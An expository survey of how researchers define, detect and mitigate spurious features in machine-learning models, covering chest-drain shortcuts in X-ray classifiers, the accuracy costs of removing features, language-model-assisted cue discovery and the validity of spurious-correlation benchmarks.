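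### Opposite uses of the word

Published definitions sometimes contradict each other. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify pictures of clothing to which they had added one of ten colours. They call colour spurious when it is random, and not spurious when it fully matches the label. Most researchers would say the reverse. In experiments such as Colored MNIST, colour that matches the label in training is the spurious feature, and random colour is only noise.

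They use the term this way because they study which features a network actually uses. They define a spurious feature as one that the network represents internally but does not use for its output. Random colour fits this definition because a simple classifier could still read it from the network's internal activity. They compared this classifier approach with a method based on how a network's output responds to small changes in its input, and that method detected colour only to the extent that colour helped with the task.

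This result is useful to anyone who wants to know what a network relies on. However, Walker and colleagues also write that their method "effectively filters out spurious correlations". A reader who takes the phrase in its usual sense would expect the method to remove a colour that matches the label, but the method keeps it.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, study reward models, which score a language model's answers and so guide its training. If graders often preferred answers that contained lists, the language model may learn to give a student bullet points instead of an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe. Gupta and colleagues define a spurious criterion $s$ as one whose correlation with the true quality $R$ is negligible:

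$$|\rho(s,R)|\le\tilde\epsilon.$$

They add that such a criterion may have correlated with quality in training. However, the formula assumes a single distribution of questions and answers, and the result depends on which distribution we use. Bullet points that went with good answers in the training data aren't spurious there, but they become spurious when the questions change.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a scoring formula built only from relevant criteria has a lower error than one of the same size that includes spurious ones. This is hardly surprising, because they define spurious criteria as unrelated to quality, and such criteria can't improve the score much. The proof doesn't explain why a model would come to rely on bullet points, since that reliance requires a correlation at some stage.

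Ye and colleagues describe a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" and, unlike Gupta and colleagues, also require it to occur with more than one label. Water meets this requirement in the collection with a 95 per cent match, because 25 landbirds are on water. With a 100 per cent match, each background occurs with only one label, so neither background counts as spurious under their definition.

The table shows whether the background is spurious under each of these definitions when the task is to name the bird in the photographs. The answers for Walker and colleagues' definition are based on the assumption that the network uses the background whenever it helps.

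| Definition | Background unrelated to bird | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meaning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | No | Yes, if "non-predictive" means "irrelevant" | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Walker and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Gupta and colleagues' definition differs from the usual meaning in every column. A developer applying it literally to the training photographs would remove backgrounds unrelated to the birds and keep those that matched them perfectly.

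## Whether a model should ignore a spurious feature

Once developers decide that a feature is spurious, they usually try to stop their model from using it. Their main reason is reliability, since a model that ignores the background keeps working when the background changes. Another is fairness, because the mistakes fall mostly on people who don't fit the correlation, such as blond men in the celebrity photographs. Some developers also want a model to use relevant features even where a spurious one would lead to the same answers.

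A model can ignore a feature that it is able to detect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that screens résumés. The program may represent an applicant's gender internally, as long as its score doesn't depend on gender.

Using a spurious feature can reduce errors, as in the example of the cows and camels, where the animal was blurred in 16 per cent of the pictures. A rule that fell back on the background for those pictures made a tenth as many errors as one that always ignored it, which erred on 8 per cent of all the pictures. At a new place where the background matches the animal in a proportion $q$ of the pictures, the fallback rule errs on $16(1-q)$ per cent, which is less than 8 whenever $q$ is above a half. The two rules tie if the correlation vanishes, and the fallback rule does worse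 only where the background is wrong more often than right.

A rule that uses only the background is much more fragile, because it misclassifies half the pictures if the correlation vanishes. Much of the harm therefore comes from models that rely on the background when the animal is clearly visible.

### Bird feeders and graffiti

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature spurious if it often accompanies a class without implying it, and the classifier has learned it as a sign of that class. It calls a spurious feature harmful only if the feature alone can make the classifier predict the class when the object is not in the image.

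Their main example is the hummingbird. A bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of a feeder is visible in another 15 per cent. Four ImageNet classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, including some pictures of feeders with bees on them. An ordinary test set may not reveal this fault, because these feeders appear only with hummingbirds in ImageNet's training pictures.

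Suppose a classifier answers "hummingbird" when the score for that class reaches 4, and that a clear hummingbird adds 5 points and a blurred one adds 3. If a feeder adds 2 points, it raises the score enough for the classifier to recognize a blurred hummingbird, but not enough to produce the label alone. If a feeder adds 4 points, the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

To find harmful features, Neuhaus and colleagues split each class's score into components. Starting from a plain grey picture, they generated an image that increased one component as much as possible. If, for example, the image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, they had good reason to suspect that component. One researcher checked ten components for every ImageNet class in about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed the suspected ones. They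 found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

SpuFix removes anything a spurious component adds to a class's score, without retraining the network. If a classifier had learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds, SpuFix would stop it from labelling empty feeders as hummingbirds, but the classifier would also miss a blurred hummingbird at a feeder. This loss seems small on ImageNet, where SpuFix had a negligible effect on test accuracy, perhaps because few of the images are that unclear.

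In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) automatically found the feeder in a newer type of network, along with graffiti as a sign of a freight car, another pair that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified. Their method translates the network's internal activity into separate concepts and flags those that strongly influence a class but seldom occur with it in pictures from three collections. They call a concept causal if it strongly influences a class and often occurs with it.

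Under this rule, graffiti is spurious because most freight cars have none, but rails would probably count as causal because nearly every freight car stands on them. The method therefore seems best at finding shortcuts that rarely appear with the object, and it could miss those that nearly always do. Chen and colleagues show its results for only two classes.

### Accuracy lost on balanced data

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features already determine the label. They studied linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features, in the overparameterised case, where there are more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. They assumed that training finds the set with the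 smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in this setting.

In their simplest example, the label is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, so $s$ adds no information beyond the core features $z_1$ and $z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, which makes $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0, so the squared weights sum to 4. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, so the squared weights sum to 2.

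Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the second model in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$, although $z_2$ was zero in training. The correct weight is 2. Removing $s$ returns the weight to 0, which increases the error on $z_2$ whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

The general result has the same form. Write $\theta$ for the true weights and $\beta$ for the weights that produce $s$. Split each into a "seen" part, along the directions in which the training data vary, and an "unseen" part, along all the others. The models' effective weights are

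$$\text{without } s:\ \theta_{\text{seen}}, \qquad \text{with } s:\ \theta_{\text{seen}}+w\,\beta_{\text{unseen}}, \qquad w=\frac{\theta_{\text{seen}}\cdot\beta_{\text{seen}}}{1+\lVert\beta_{\text{seen}}\rVert^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is the one the second model gives to $s$. The term with $\beta_{\text{unseen}}$ covers the directions absent from the training data. In those directions, the model without $s$ uses zero, while the second model uses an estimate based on $s$. Removing $s$ hurts when that estimate is closer to the truth than zero is.

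Developers often balance the data instead, so that each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. Balancing doesn't make it safe to remove the feature. In the following invented example, $y=z_1+z_3+z_4$ and $s=z_1+z_2+z_4$. The model trains on A to D, and the developer tests it on B to E.

| Example | $z_1,z_2,z_3,z_4$ | $s$ | Correct $y$ | Prediction without $s$ | Prediction with $s$ |
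|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each combination of $s$ and $y$ occurs once in each set, so $s$ by itself carries no information about $y$. The model still gives $s$ a weight of 1/3 because this allows a smaller weight on $z_1$, which moves the prediction on E closer to the correct answer. Khani and Liang proved that for almost any list of labels and spurious values, removing $s$ helps with some choice of core features and hurts with another. A developer therefore can't tell whether removing $s$ will help from the relation between $s$ and $y$ alone.

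They then tried removal on real data. They trained a small network on 1,000 photographs from CelebA to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
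| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered accuracy by one point on average, but it raised accuracy for people who wore only one of the two items and lowered it for everyone else. Earrings were presumably still visible in the photographs, so the network may not have ignored them entirely.

Khani and Liang replaced 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token in online comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless ones and fell by 40 for toxic ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a moderator worries more about silencing people or leaving abuse online. Some of the drop in accuracy also shouldn't count against the model, because the annotators had labelled remarks such as "username is gay"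 as toxic.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. For example, a model might give a core feature and two spurious features a weight of 2/3 each. Deleting one spurious feature then raises the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang saw a similar effect in CelebA, where removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings.

The theory applies most strongly when data are scarce. In a third experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. More examples leave fewer unseen directions, so removing a spurious feature should cause less of this harm to a model with plenty of relevant data.

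### Putting an unstable feature to use in a new place

Khani and Liang recovered part of the accuracy lost by removing the spurious feature. They used the model with the feature to label 50,000 extra photographs, then trained a model without the earrings entry on those labels as well as the original ones. This second model reached 83.2 per cent accuracy on CelebA, nearly as high as the first.

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do the reverse. They use a model restricted to stable features to work out how a new environment's unstable features relate to the label. Their method has five steps:

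1. Using labelled data from several environments, train a classifier on stable features only, for instance by invariant risk minimisation. Calibrate it, so that it is right 75 per cent of the time when its confidence is 75 per cent.
2. In the new environment, use this classifier to label examples that nobody has labelled. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
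4. Correct the second classifier's output for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the outputs of the two classifiers.

The coloured digits example shows why this works. Shape gives the right label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Suppose that only 10 per cent of red digits in the new environment have the label 1. Three-quarters of those get the pseudo-label 1, and so do a quarter of the other 90 per cent, by mistake. So 30 per cent of red digits get the pseudo-label 1, and the second classifier learns that rate.

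The correction recovers the true one. Write $U$ for the unstable feature, $\hat Y$ for the pseudo-label, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ for the pseudo-labels' accuracy on examples whose true label is 0 and 1. Then

$$P(Y=1\mid U)=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}=\frac{0.30+0.75-1}{0.75+0.75-1}=0.10.$$

No true labels from the new environment are necessary, because a calibrated classifier's confidence shows how often it is right. If the two labels are equally common, the last step multiplies the odds. For a red digit with the shape of a 1-labelled digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for the label 1 and colour gives 9 to 1 against. The result is 3 to 1 against, so the combined classifier answers 0. It is right 90 per cent of the time, although it learned from labels that were right only 75 per cent of the time. (Eastwood and colleagues use probabilities in place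 of yes-or-no pseudo-labels, which changes the intermediate figures but not the answer.)

The formula requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among examples with the same label in the same environment. Otherwise the pseudo-labels might be wrong more often for red digits than for green ones, and a single pair of accuracies couldn't correct for both error rates. Photos of cows and camels could easily break this condition. If dust blurs more of the pictures taken in deserts, pseudo-labels based on shape will be less accurate there than in pastures. The stable classifier must also do better than chance, though a small margin is sufficient with enough unlabelled data.

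The method scored 88.1 per cent on the digits with the colours reversed, compared with 70.6 per cent for its own stable classifier and 27.9 per cent for ordinary training. A network trained on true labels from the new environment scored 89.9 per cent. The method also did well on artificial data that violated the independence condition, and Eastwood and colleagues can only partly explain why.

The gains on real pictures were smaller. For models trained on three styles of picture and tested on a fourth, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7 to 71.8 per cent on sketches and from 93.7 to 95.8 per cent on photographs. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it did about as well as other methods once all were properly tuned. The method also requires finding the stable features first, which again takes several informative environments or prior knowledge.

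### The chest drain

Whether a model should ignore a spurious feature depends heavily on what the model is for. In chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, for example, the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition appears as a clear line, often much easier to see than the collapse.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted drains in 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs:

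| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 581 | 179 |
| No collapsed lung | 293 | 2,009 |

A program that flags every chest drain and nothing else would find 76 per cent of the collapsed lungs, but none of the 179 without a drain. If a researcher wants treated cases from an archive, the same program would find all 581, along with 293 others. Evidence from the lung would help separate the two groups, but a lung that has re-expanded under treatment may look normal, so the researcher might want some of the 293 too.

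The best-known measurement of the problem is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). While reviewing a network's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. It did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since untreated cases can be fatal while treated ones are usually benign. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar drop, from 0.85 to 0.77.

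Newer networks still use drains. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained networks and concluded that they used drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. The networks did much worse at outlining the collapsed area, where a drain is little help. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen and colleagues found that among patients without a collapsed lung, their model scored a collapse as more likely when the X-ray showed a drain.

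Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured the trade-off. They trained a network on X-rays in which 75 per cent of patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 75 per cent of the others had none. They tested it on patients who fitted this pattern and on patients who did not.

| Test patients | AUC of ordinary network | AUC after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
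| Collapsed lung with a drain, or neither | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain only | 0.23 | 0.73 |

An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing. Given an ill, untreated patient and a healthy patient who had a drain, the network ranked the healthy one as more likely to be ill about 77 per cent of the time.

The recalibration adjusts the scores of patients with and without drains separately, as if the condition were equally common in both groups. Suppose the condition affects three-quarters of patients with drains and a quarter of those without. A score of 0.6 for a patient with a drain means odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 3 to cancel the drain's contribution gives odds of 0.5 to 1, or a score of 0.33. For a patient without a drain, multiplying the odds by 3 raises a score of 0.4 to 0.67, so the second patient now ranks higher. The system needs information about whether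 each patient has a drain to make this correction, so it does not ignore the drain.

The recalibrated scores are clearly better for an emergency department, but they would lose most of a nearly perfect ranking in an archive of patients who fit the pattern. Kina and Petersen used small test sets and deliberately built in the correlation, so figures from a real hospital should be less extreme.

Removing a spurious feature's influence can also improve a model for all patients, if it forces the model to learn the disease itself. Rueckel and colleagues trained one model partly on X-rays with the edge of the collapsed lung marked, and a later one on a set in which every positive case was marked this way. The AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for cases without chest drains and from 0.767 to 0.892 for cases with them. The later model was also trained on X-rays from more hospitals, so the markings may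 not account for all of the improvement.

Another option is to leave out X-rays with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems built this way, both with AUCs above 0.94. This approach suits a tool for untreated patients, but it gives little idea of how the systems would handle X-rays that show a drain.

Reducing a model's reliance on drains doesn't necessarily make it good at detecting collapsed lungs. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a model meant for use before a drain is inserted. Before optimisation, 40 per cent of its false alarms came from X-rays with drains. Optimisation cut that to 19 per cent, close to the 16 per cent expected if drains played no part. Yet at its default setting the model still misses about a third of collapsed lungs on X-rays without drains. Fel and colleagues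 trained a simple classifier on data in which drains matched the disease perfectly, and its worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent. Training on balanced data raised that to 56.0 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Fairness is another reason to make a model ignore a spurious feature. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model detected collapsed lungs with significantly different accuracy in men and women. The difference was no longer significant when the test set had the same proportion of chest drains in both sexes, so drains apparently explained much of it.

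### Weighing average accuracy against reliability

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the share of cases in use where the feature points to the wrong label. Let $g$ be the accuracy gained by using the feature in the other cases, $h$ the accuracy lost in the misleading ones, and $c$ how many times worse a mistake is in a misleading case. Using the feature is the better choice if

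$$(1-p)\,g > p\,h\,c.$$

Chen and colleagues removed background concepts from a network on Waterbirds. Accuracy fell from 98 to 95 per cent for landbirds on land and rose from 48 to 71 per cent for waterbirds on land, so $g$ is 0.03 and $h$ is 0.23. If all mistakes are equally bad, removal is better when waterbirds make up more than about 12 per cent of the birds on land. They make up 1.6 per cent in the training set, so removal would lower average accuracy on similar pictures. But if missing a waterbird is ten times as bad as missing a landbird, the threshold drops to 1.3 per cent, and removal is better even at the training set's proportion.

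Using the spurious feature therefore makes the most sense when a developer knows where the model will run, has checked the correlation there, and can keep checking it, especially if the core feature is often unclear, which raises $g$. The archive search meets these conditions. In an emergency department, the misleading cases are the patients the model is supposed to find, so $c$ is large and removal is better. Removal is also safer for a model released to the public, because its developer can't estimate $p$ for every user.

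A developer may not have to choose between using a spurious feature and ignoring it. Eastwood and colleagues' method can relearn how the feature relates to the label in a new setting, given unlabelled data from that setting and features that are roughly independent given the label. Another option is to train the model to use the feature only as a fallback. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise springer spaniels by the tongue when it was visible and by the ears otherwise, and heatmaps and masking tests suggested that it followed this rule. A similar rule might let a wildlife classifier use the background only when the animal is blurred, though Fel and colleagues didn't test that.

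None of this addresses the objection that a model shouldn't use the feature at all. An employer who thinks gender should play no part in hiring will want a résumé screener to ignore it even if $p$ is zero.

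## How expectations are written into annotations, instructions and benchmarks

An employer's rule that gender should play no part in hiring has no effect on a model until someone turns it into a procedure, such as a question for annotators, an instruction that the model receives with its input, or a division of the test data into groups. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers their question about relevance, while several newer projects ask a language model instead.

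### Asking a language model what is irrelevant

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) look for cues that mislead multimodal models, which take both pictures and text. For each object, they prompt the language model GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear in pictures of it. They then filter the list by asking GPT-4 whether each thing is part of the object, and whether the thing and the object can each exist without the other. This rules out a screen as a spurious cue for a laptop, because a screen is part of a laptop, but allows a road as a spurious cue for a fire hydrant.

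An object detector then scores every picture for the presence of a road, and the researchers compare the pictures with the highest and lowest scores:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hydrant, road})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hydrant, no road}).$$

Hosseini and colleagues ask a model whether a picture contains a hydrant, and take a large gap in "yes" answers between pictures with and without a road as a sign that the road is spurious. Llama-3.2 recognised 96 per cent of hydrants in street scenes and 83 per cent in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often for street scenes as for random pictures.

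The false reports are the stronger evidence, since anyone would agree that reporting a hydrant that isn't there is a mistake. The drop from 96 to 83 per cent is harder to interpret, because pictures of hydrants in warehouses may be difficult for other reasons, and a person who only glimpsed the hydrant would also find the road helpful.

Nobody in this procedure judges whether roads are irrelevant to hydrants. Human annotators checked only whether the detector had found the cue, and agreed with it on 93 per cent of sampled cases from one photo collection and 90 per cent from another. Other language models proposed many of the same cues as GPT-4, but this agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The filter questions are also about what is possible rather than what is usual. A fish can exist out of water, for example on a fishmonger's slab, so water could count as spurious for a fish.

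Fel and colleagues tried two wordings of such a question on chest X-rays. They used their training set in which chest drains appeared in all the X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs and in no others. They split the network's internal activity into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated patients with collapsed lungs from the rest. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each feature from 0 to 10.

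| Question, in paraphrase | Features scoring 8 or more | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does this mark a tube, drain, catheter or line? | 24 | Drains at various angles |
| Does this mark a spurious cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung? | 38 | Drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text, the image border |

Both sets captured the drain well. On a scale where 1 means that the selected features fully cover the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a drain, they scored 0.982 and 0.983. (The researchers did this on 600 other X-rays, which they had balanced for drains using existing labels.)

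That agreement covers only where the drains are. Whether a drain should count as evidence of a collapsed lung depends on the model's purpose. The researchers, not the language model, had already decided that medical equipment was spurious. Their instructions for the broader question told the language model to look for equipment, and it found the features that matched.

### Two annotators and 1,717 mistakes

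People had more influence on SpuriVerse, a benchmark of questions about pictures. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with questions that the multimodal model GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for mistakes that a spurious correlation might explain.

| Step | Who or what decides | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect questions from existing benchmarks | | 55,911 |
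| Keep those GPT-4o got wrong | The benchmarks' answer keys | 11,225 |
| Keep mistakes that seem due to a spurious correlation | GPT-4o | 1,717 |
| Check the explanation and correct the cue | Two members of the research team | 194 |
| Keep cues that lower accuracy by at least 30 points | Three models, on generated pictures | 124 |

In the third step, the researchers asked GPT-4o a leading question. They told it that the mistake was probably due to a spurious correlation and asked for the two most likely cues. The two annotators then worked "with agreement", and Yang and colleagues do not report how often they would have agreed if they had worked separately. The closest measure is the agreement between the annotators and GPT-4o. The annotators accepted only 11 per cent of the mistakes that GPT-4o had attributed to a spurious correlation.

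The last step is a useful check because it tests the cue directly. For each question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without, such as a sunny scene with and without an umbrella. With so few pictures, about a third of the candidates would pass by luck even if the cues had no effect, assuming that each of the three models was right 60 per cent of the time and that their answers were independent. The actual pass rate was 64 per cent, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the passes.

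Yang and colleagues describe spurious correlations in three ways. They call them irrelevant to the true label in their introduction and non-causal in their prompt to GPT-4o, and they later say that the cues they want are not necessarily irrelevant but are not generally reliable. An umbrella is clearly relevant to the weather, so only the last description fits it well. The benchmark also includes an example of a model mistaking a mannequin for a person. Many people would call that a perceptual error, since looking like a person is normally strong evidence of being one.

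None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9 per cent on the original 124 questions, while random guessing would score 40.7 per cent. The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best model scored 51.5 per cent.

Training on such pictures greatly improved the models' results on cues they hadn't seen. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on original questions held back from training, but fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent on ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues infer that some of the models' normal performance depends on shortcuts. The fall could also occur because a model trained only on trick questions learns to avoid the obvious answer.

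### Telling the model what to ignore

A user could instead tell the model what to ignore. When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o about spurious features, its score on the original questions rose from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. But Hosseini and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from naming the cues in the prompt.

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, build the instruction into the network's calculations. They leave the original parameters $W$ alone and add several small sets of trainable adjustments, $\Delta W_k$, one for each kind of evidence, such as a film's plot or the look of its poster. The instruction $I$ sets a gate $a_k(I)$ between 0 and 1 for each set:

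$$W'=W+\sum_k a_k(I)\,\Delta W_k.$$

Chung and colleagues train the same model to predict a film's genre either by focusing on the plot or by ignoring it. They do this by changing the training label. Examples meant to encourage use of the plot are labelled with the film's real genre, while those meant to encourage use of the poster's appearance are labelled with the genre that another model guesses from colours, lettering and layout.

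They measured reliance by how much the log-probability of the label changes when a gate moves slightly.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to "core" gates | Sensitivity to "spurious" gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The reversal shows that the instruction changes which adjustments matter. It is weaker evidence about the poster itself, because a gate controls a set of parameters rather than the colours in a picture.

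A model trained to name the genre that a poster suggests has learned a different task from naming the film's real genre, even though the list of possible answers is the same. A designer who wants to know whether a poster looks like a horror film needs a model that does the first task, and the plot is a distraction for that purpose. Chung and colleagues say that the task stays the same whatever the instruction, because the list of genres doesn't change and they always score the answers against the real genre. They also call the poster's colours "spurious" under every instruction.

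If "spurious" means "not what the developer wanted", the plot, rather than the poster, should be called spurious when the designer makes this request. The other two views give no reason for this change, because the request doesn't affect the causal link between a film's genre and its poster, or the chance that next year's horror posters will look different.

The same kind of evidence can be core in one task and spurious in another, even when the instruction stays the same. In Chung and colleagues' annotations, the meaning of the words is mostly core for film genres. A larger share of it is spurious for recordings of actors expressing emotions, because what the actors say has little to do with the emotion. Several of the 20 kinds of feature most strongly associated with the labels were mostly annotated as spurious, so predictive strength doesn't separate the two categories either.

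For robots that follow spoken or written commands, the instruction can be part of the definition of a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, write $T$ for the task named in the instruction, $U$ for what the robot needs to see to carry it out, $Z$ for an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ for the action. The intended policy and the shortcut are

$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,T), \qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z).$$

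The shortcut policy uses the cue instead of the instruction. In one experiment, a real robot arm learned from demonstrations in which a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup, with a blue towel in the background, always went to the left. The researchers then paired the instruction for each side with the cup and background of the other.

| Setting and model | Obeyed the instruction | Followed the cue | Obeyed, after retraining | Followed the cue, after retraining |
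|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, SmolVLA | 47.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Real robot, SmolVLA-V1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulator, π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| Simulator, SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |

The cue in the simulator was the camera's viewpoint. The retraining, called task scrubbing, keeps altering the network's visual features so that a second network can't easily identify the task from them, which makes the instruction the more dependable guide. In the last row, the original SmolVLA never followed the cue but still failed nine times in ten, so a model can avoid the shortcut and still not follow the instruction. The real-robot figures come from one trained model per condition and 20 trials per arrangement.

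Suppose the operator now says, "Put green cups on the right and purple cups on the left." The demonstrations fit this instruction just as well, but the colour of the cup now belongs to $U$ instead of $Z$, so a robot that sorts by colour is doing what it was asked. Gerigk and colleagues' definition accommodates this change because it doesn't treat colour as spurious in itself. To apply the definition, however, someone must say which visible things the instruction makes relevant, and ordinary instructions often leave that open.

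### Twenty-two methods on eight benchmarks

A benchmark author has to make a similar choice when dividing the data into groups. To examine what this means for methods of reducing reliance on spurious features, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. They found that the benchmarks ranked the methods very differently. Retraining a network's last layer on balanced data was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a benchmark of everyday objects, animals and plants in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

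They then proposed three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

- **Ordinary training must fail.** A network trained in the usual way should be noticeably less accurate on some groups than on others. If it isn't, there is no problem for the methods to fix.
- **The benchmark must separate methods.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Bell and colleagues call this convergent validity. The more alike two benchmarks are, the more alike their rankings should be.

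The last requirement needs a measure of likeness. Theirs is a statistic, $K$, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained in the ordinary way. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_g$ is the size of the example's group, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. If $M_{\text{ERM}}$ gives the correct label for a picture a probability of 0.2 and $M_{\text{RW}}$ gives it 0.75, the log ratio for that picture is $\ln(0.75/0.2) \approx 1.32$, which is also the value of $K$ for Waterbirds.

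When Bell and colleagues covered the backgrounds with noise, $K$ fell because the network could no longer make much use of the scenery. Birds and backgrounds still matched as often as before, so a measure of how often they match would miss this change. Covering the birds with noise raised $K$.

| Benchmark | Task | Attribute treated as spurious | $K$ | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 2.39 | None |
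| CheXpert | Any finding on a chest X-ray | Race and gender | 1.35 | None |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 1.32 | None |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Group mentioned | 1.00 | None |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | None |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object | Background, but unlabelled | −0.01 | All three |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words | −0.15 | Similar benchmarks must agree |
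| NICO++ | Everyday objects, animals and plants | Setting, such as grass or dim light | −0.47 | None |

ImageNetBG failed because the version tested has no background labels, so the methods had to use the object classes as groups. The benchmark's creators expected models to ignore the background, but those groups did not express that expectation.

The verdict on MultiNLI is less certain. It fits Joshi and colleagues' argument that a model needs negation to read correctly, in which case training the model to ignore negation would be a mistake. But Bell and colleagues warn that values of $K$ from different base networks aren't comparable, and they used one network for language and another for pictures. MultiNLI's value can therefore be compared only with that of CivilComments, the one other language benchmark.

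NICO++ passed even though its $K$ is negative, which means that reweighting made the worst group's labels less probable. The three requirements do not include a positive $K$, so a benchmark can meet them while hardly testing reliance on a spurious feature.

They also built two benchmarks as checks. Citybirds, which is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ and convergent validity as the original. The second, a set of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, should fail on convergent validity because the region is too hard to detect to be useful, and it did.

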